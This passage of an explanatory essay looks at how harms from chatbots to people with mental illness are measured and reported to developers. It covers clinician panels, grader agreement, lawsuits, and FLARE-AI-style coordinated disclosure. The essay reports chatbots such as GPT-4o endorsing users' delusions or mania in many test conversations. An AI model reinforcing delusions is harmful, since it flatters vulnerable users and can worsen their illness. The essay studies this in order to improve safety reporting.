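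OpenAI reported a headline drop of 65% to 80%. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on the update, objects that the detailed results look very different. The comparisons differ because the headline figure covers recent ChatGPT traffic and uses the August version of GPT-5 as its baseline.

The automated test results are hard to reconcile with the clinicians' ratings. In the automated test, the share of undesired replies about mental health fell from 73% with the August GPT-5 to 8% with the October version. The clinicians found a 39% drop from GPT-4o to the October version. If they had used the same conversations and standards as the automated test, GPT-4o's share would have been only 13%, making it far safer than the August GPT-5. Most other tests of the two models contradict that, so the clinicians must have seen different conversations or judged them differently. Their figures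 are safer to rely on because the automated grader applied the same guides that OpenAI had used to train the model.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other. Pairs gave the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. If raters call half of all replies undesired, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. If they call 80% undesired, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 74% gives a kappa of 0.19. In either case, clinicians don't share a standard that a developer could train a model to meet.

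The most lasting result was probably the addition of psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models.

The network has since helped design the temporary safety notes that ChatGPT carries between conversations, advising on when to create a note, how much earlier context matters and for how long. OpenAI reported that its wider update improved safe replies in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. In September 2026 the company released MentalHealthBench, a test built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

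### Advice without case reports

None of the work OpenAI describes involves reporting harmed patients. The psychiatrists on its panel judge replies that OpenAI supplies, so they would have caught the bromide advice only if someone had already thought to ask about chloride. Panels are useful for deciding how a model should respond to a known problem, but OpenAI needs reports from emergency departments to learn about unknown ones.

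An August 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times accused companies of excluding mental health professionals from chatbot training and failing to monitor or openly report harm. OpenAI's October work addresses the first complaint, at least for its own models, but does little about the second.

Advisers also can't make a company follow their advice. OpenAI set up a separate council that month to advise it and pose questions, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). All eight members reportedly warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. OpenAI kept working on the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

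Even advice that a company accepts may not help many users. The council and the physician network both worked on a feature that lets an adult user name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if the user seems to need support (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). After the feature launched, Chatterjee reported that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, 2026).

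Reports of harm can lead a developer to act when a study has not. After the four-week experiment with MIT, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. The idea stalled because some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took it up only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users, according to the version of the New York Times investigation on the MIT Media Lab's website.

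### Outside pressure

Clinicians have also spoken to journalists. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences with patients' chatbot use to The New York Times for a January 2026 article, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. That is many times the number who have published case reports. An interview takes an hour and needs no peer review, but the journalist decides which details to print, and a paragraph in a newspaper doesn't give a developer enough detail to reproduce a failure.

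Lawsuits have drawn some of the clearest public responses from AI developers. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, Khaleej Times reports, and introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests the lawsuit added urgency, though OpenAI may already have been working on the controls.

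By February 2026 a California court had combined several mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. A court can order a company to produce records that no psychiatrist could obtain. But litigation is slow, much of the evidence may stay confidential, and the plaintiffs' claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

Support groups mostly reach developers indirectly. The Human Line Project, an important source of evidence about chatbot delusions, has supplied researchers with accounts and some chat logs. It began as a handful of people talking on Reddit and had about 200 members by January 2026, according to Michigan Public. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, funds it with money from his earlier businesses and expected that money to last about another year and a half, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI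 breaks your brain*.

Regulators can demand answers from a company only within their legal powers. The FDA's website hosts *Evaluating Use of Large Language Models for Therapy*, a set of slides by Agnew and Ong on people's use of general-purpose chatbots for therapy, but the agency's advisory committee left such chatbots out of its discussion. A one-page summary of Stanford research on delusional spirals recommends that companies report their safety protocols and test results, though these reports would not tell a regulator about individual patients.

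### What a developer needs to reproduce a failure

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports need to identify the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, through the developer interface or inside other companies' products. Most reporting systems have a field only for the model's name or provide a blank text box for the other details.

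To investigate a delusion that grew over weeks, the developer also needs the chat log, custom instructions and stored memory. Clinicians seldom have all of these, because they depend on what an ill patient knows or has saved. ChatGPT's new safety notes may be missing too, because OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

The model a patient used may also have been removed from the consumer app. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research group, published tests of 77 model variants on simulated users in crisis. It could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the developer interface, because the consumer apps no longer offered them. An outside doctor can't recreate the original setup, though the models' developers may still be able to.

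A developer may also fail to reproduce a fault by chance, because a model can give a different answer each time, so a single good reply is no reason to dismiss a doctor's report. When Moore's team retested GPT-4o on excerpts in which a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, GPT-4o endorsed the delusion in about 37% of its replies. A developer who tried once to reproduce a fault of that frequency would miss it 63% of the time. With five tries, the chance of missing it falls to about 10% (0.63⁵).

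### Borrowing from software security

Security researchers can handle flaws they find in other people's software through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the affected companies privately, gives them time to fix the flaw, and then publishes it. Longpre and colleagues have built a form, FLARE-AI, that adapts this process to AI. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter can keep the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

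A report of delusions linked to one chatbot could be very useful to several companies, because different companies' models can share a fault. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centers where organizations subscribe to tags on reports. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. If a center had a tag for delusions and Google subscribed to it, a psychiatrist's report about ChatGPT could prompt Google to check Gemini.

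FLARE-AI also defines a flaw broadly enough to include a reply that discourages a manic patient from taking medication. The reporter doesn't have to show that the reply made the patient ill. But the first question is whether the flaw has caused harm, which a psychiatrist could seldom answer with confidence, so an "uncertain" option would help.

Other parts of the process for reporting software security faults are less suited to clinical cases. Security researchers delay publication so that attackers can't use a fault before the company fixes it, but few attackers would gain from knowing that a chatbot agrees with delusions, and other doctors would benefit from knowing at once. Patients' chat logs are also more private than software reports, and relatives may recognize a patient even when names are removed. Clinical reports may need to stay open longer than software reports, which a company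 can close once it has fixed the fault, because a psychiatrist may not know for months whether a patient has bipolar disorder.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including developers, universities and security groups. None was a hospital, medical society or patient group, which may explain why the form does not fit clinical cases perfectly.

A sensible compromise would be to split the report. With the patient's permission, the psychiatrist could send the developer a short excerpt, the model version and the settings as a flaw report. The medical history would go to a health regulator or a research registry under the same case code. The developer could start work on the model's reply immediately, and the registry could follow the patient and look for similar cases.

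### Who pays for the evidence

OpenAI chooses the clinicians in its network, gives them their tasks and decides which results to publish. It describes the clinicians who graded its tests as independent but does not disclose in the October announcement whether it pays them. Even unpaid advisers may value their access to the company and hesitate to criticize it. Publishing the test conversations and the individual ratings would let other clinicians check the results.

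OpenAI also funds outside research. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million in grants for work on AI and mental health, and it received more than 1,000 applications, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). A panel that included OpenAI researchers chose the winners, and the company wanted results that could inform its safety work. Such grants can pay for studies that nobody else would fund, and the funding doesn't prove that a finding is biased. But OpenAI is considering expanding the program, so many researchers in a small field now have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

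OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also shared anonymized information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviors Transluce measured. Transluce published its transcripts and grades, along with a template of its legal agreements with the companies.

Its results still reflected poorly on some of them. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The consumer apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise generally no safer than the developer interface.

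A psychiatrist whom a plaintiff's lawyer pays to testify also has a conflict of interest, because the payment is a reason to emphasize the chatbot's part in an illness. The psychiatrist should disclose the payment in any case report.

The developer's own conflict of interest is probably the most important, because the developer decides whether to act on a warning. According to Khaleej Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025, the month of the safer update, that the new version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.
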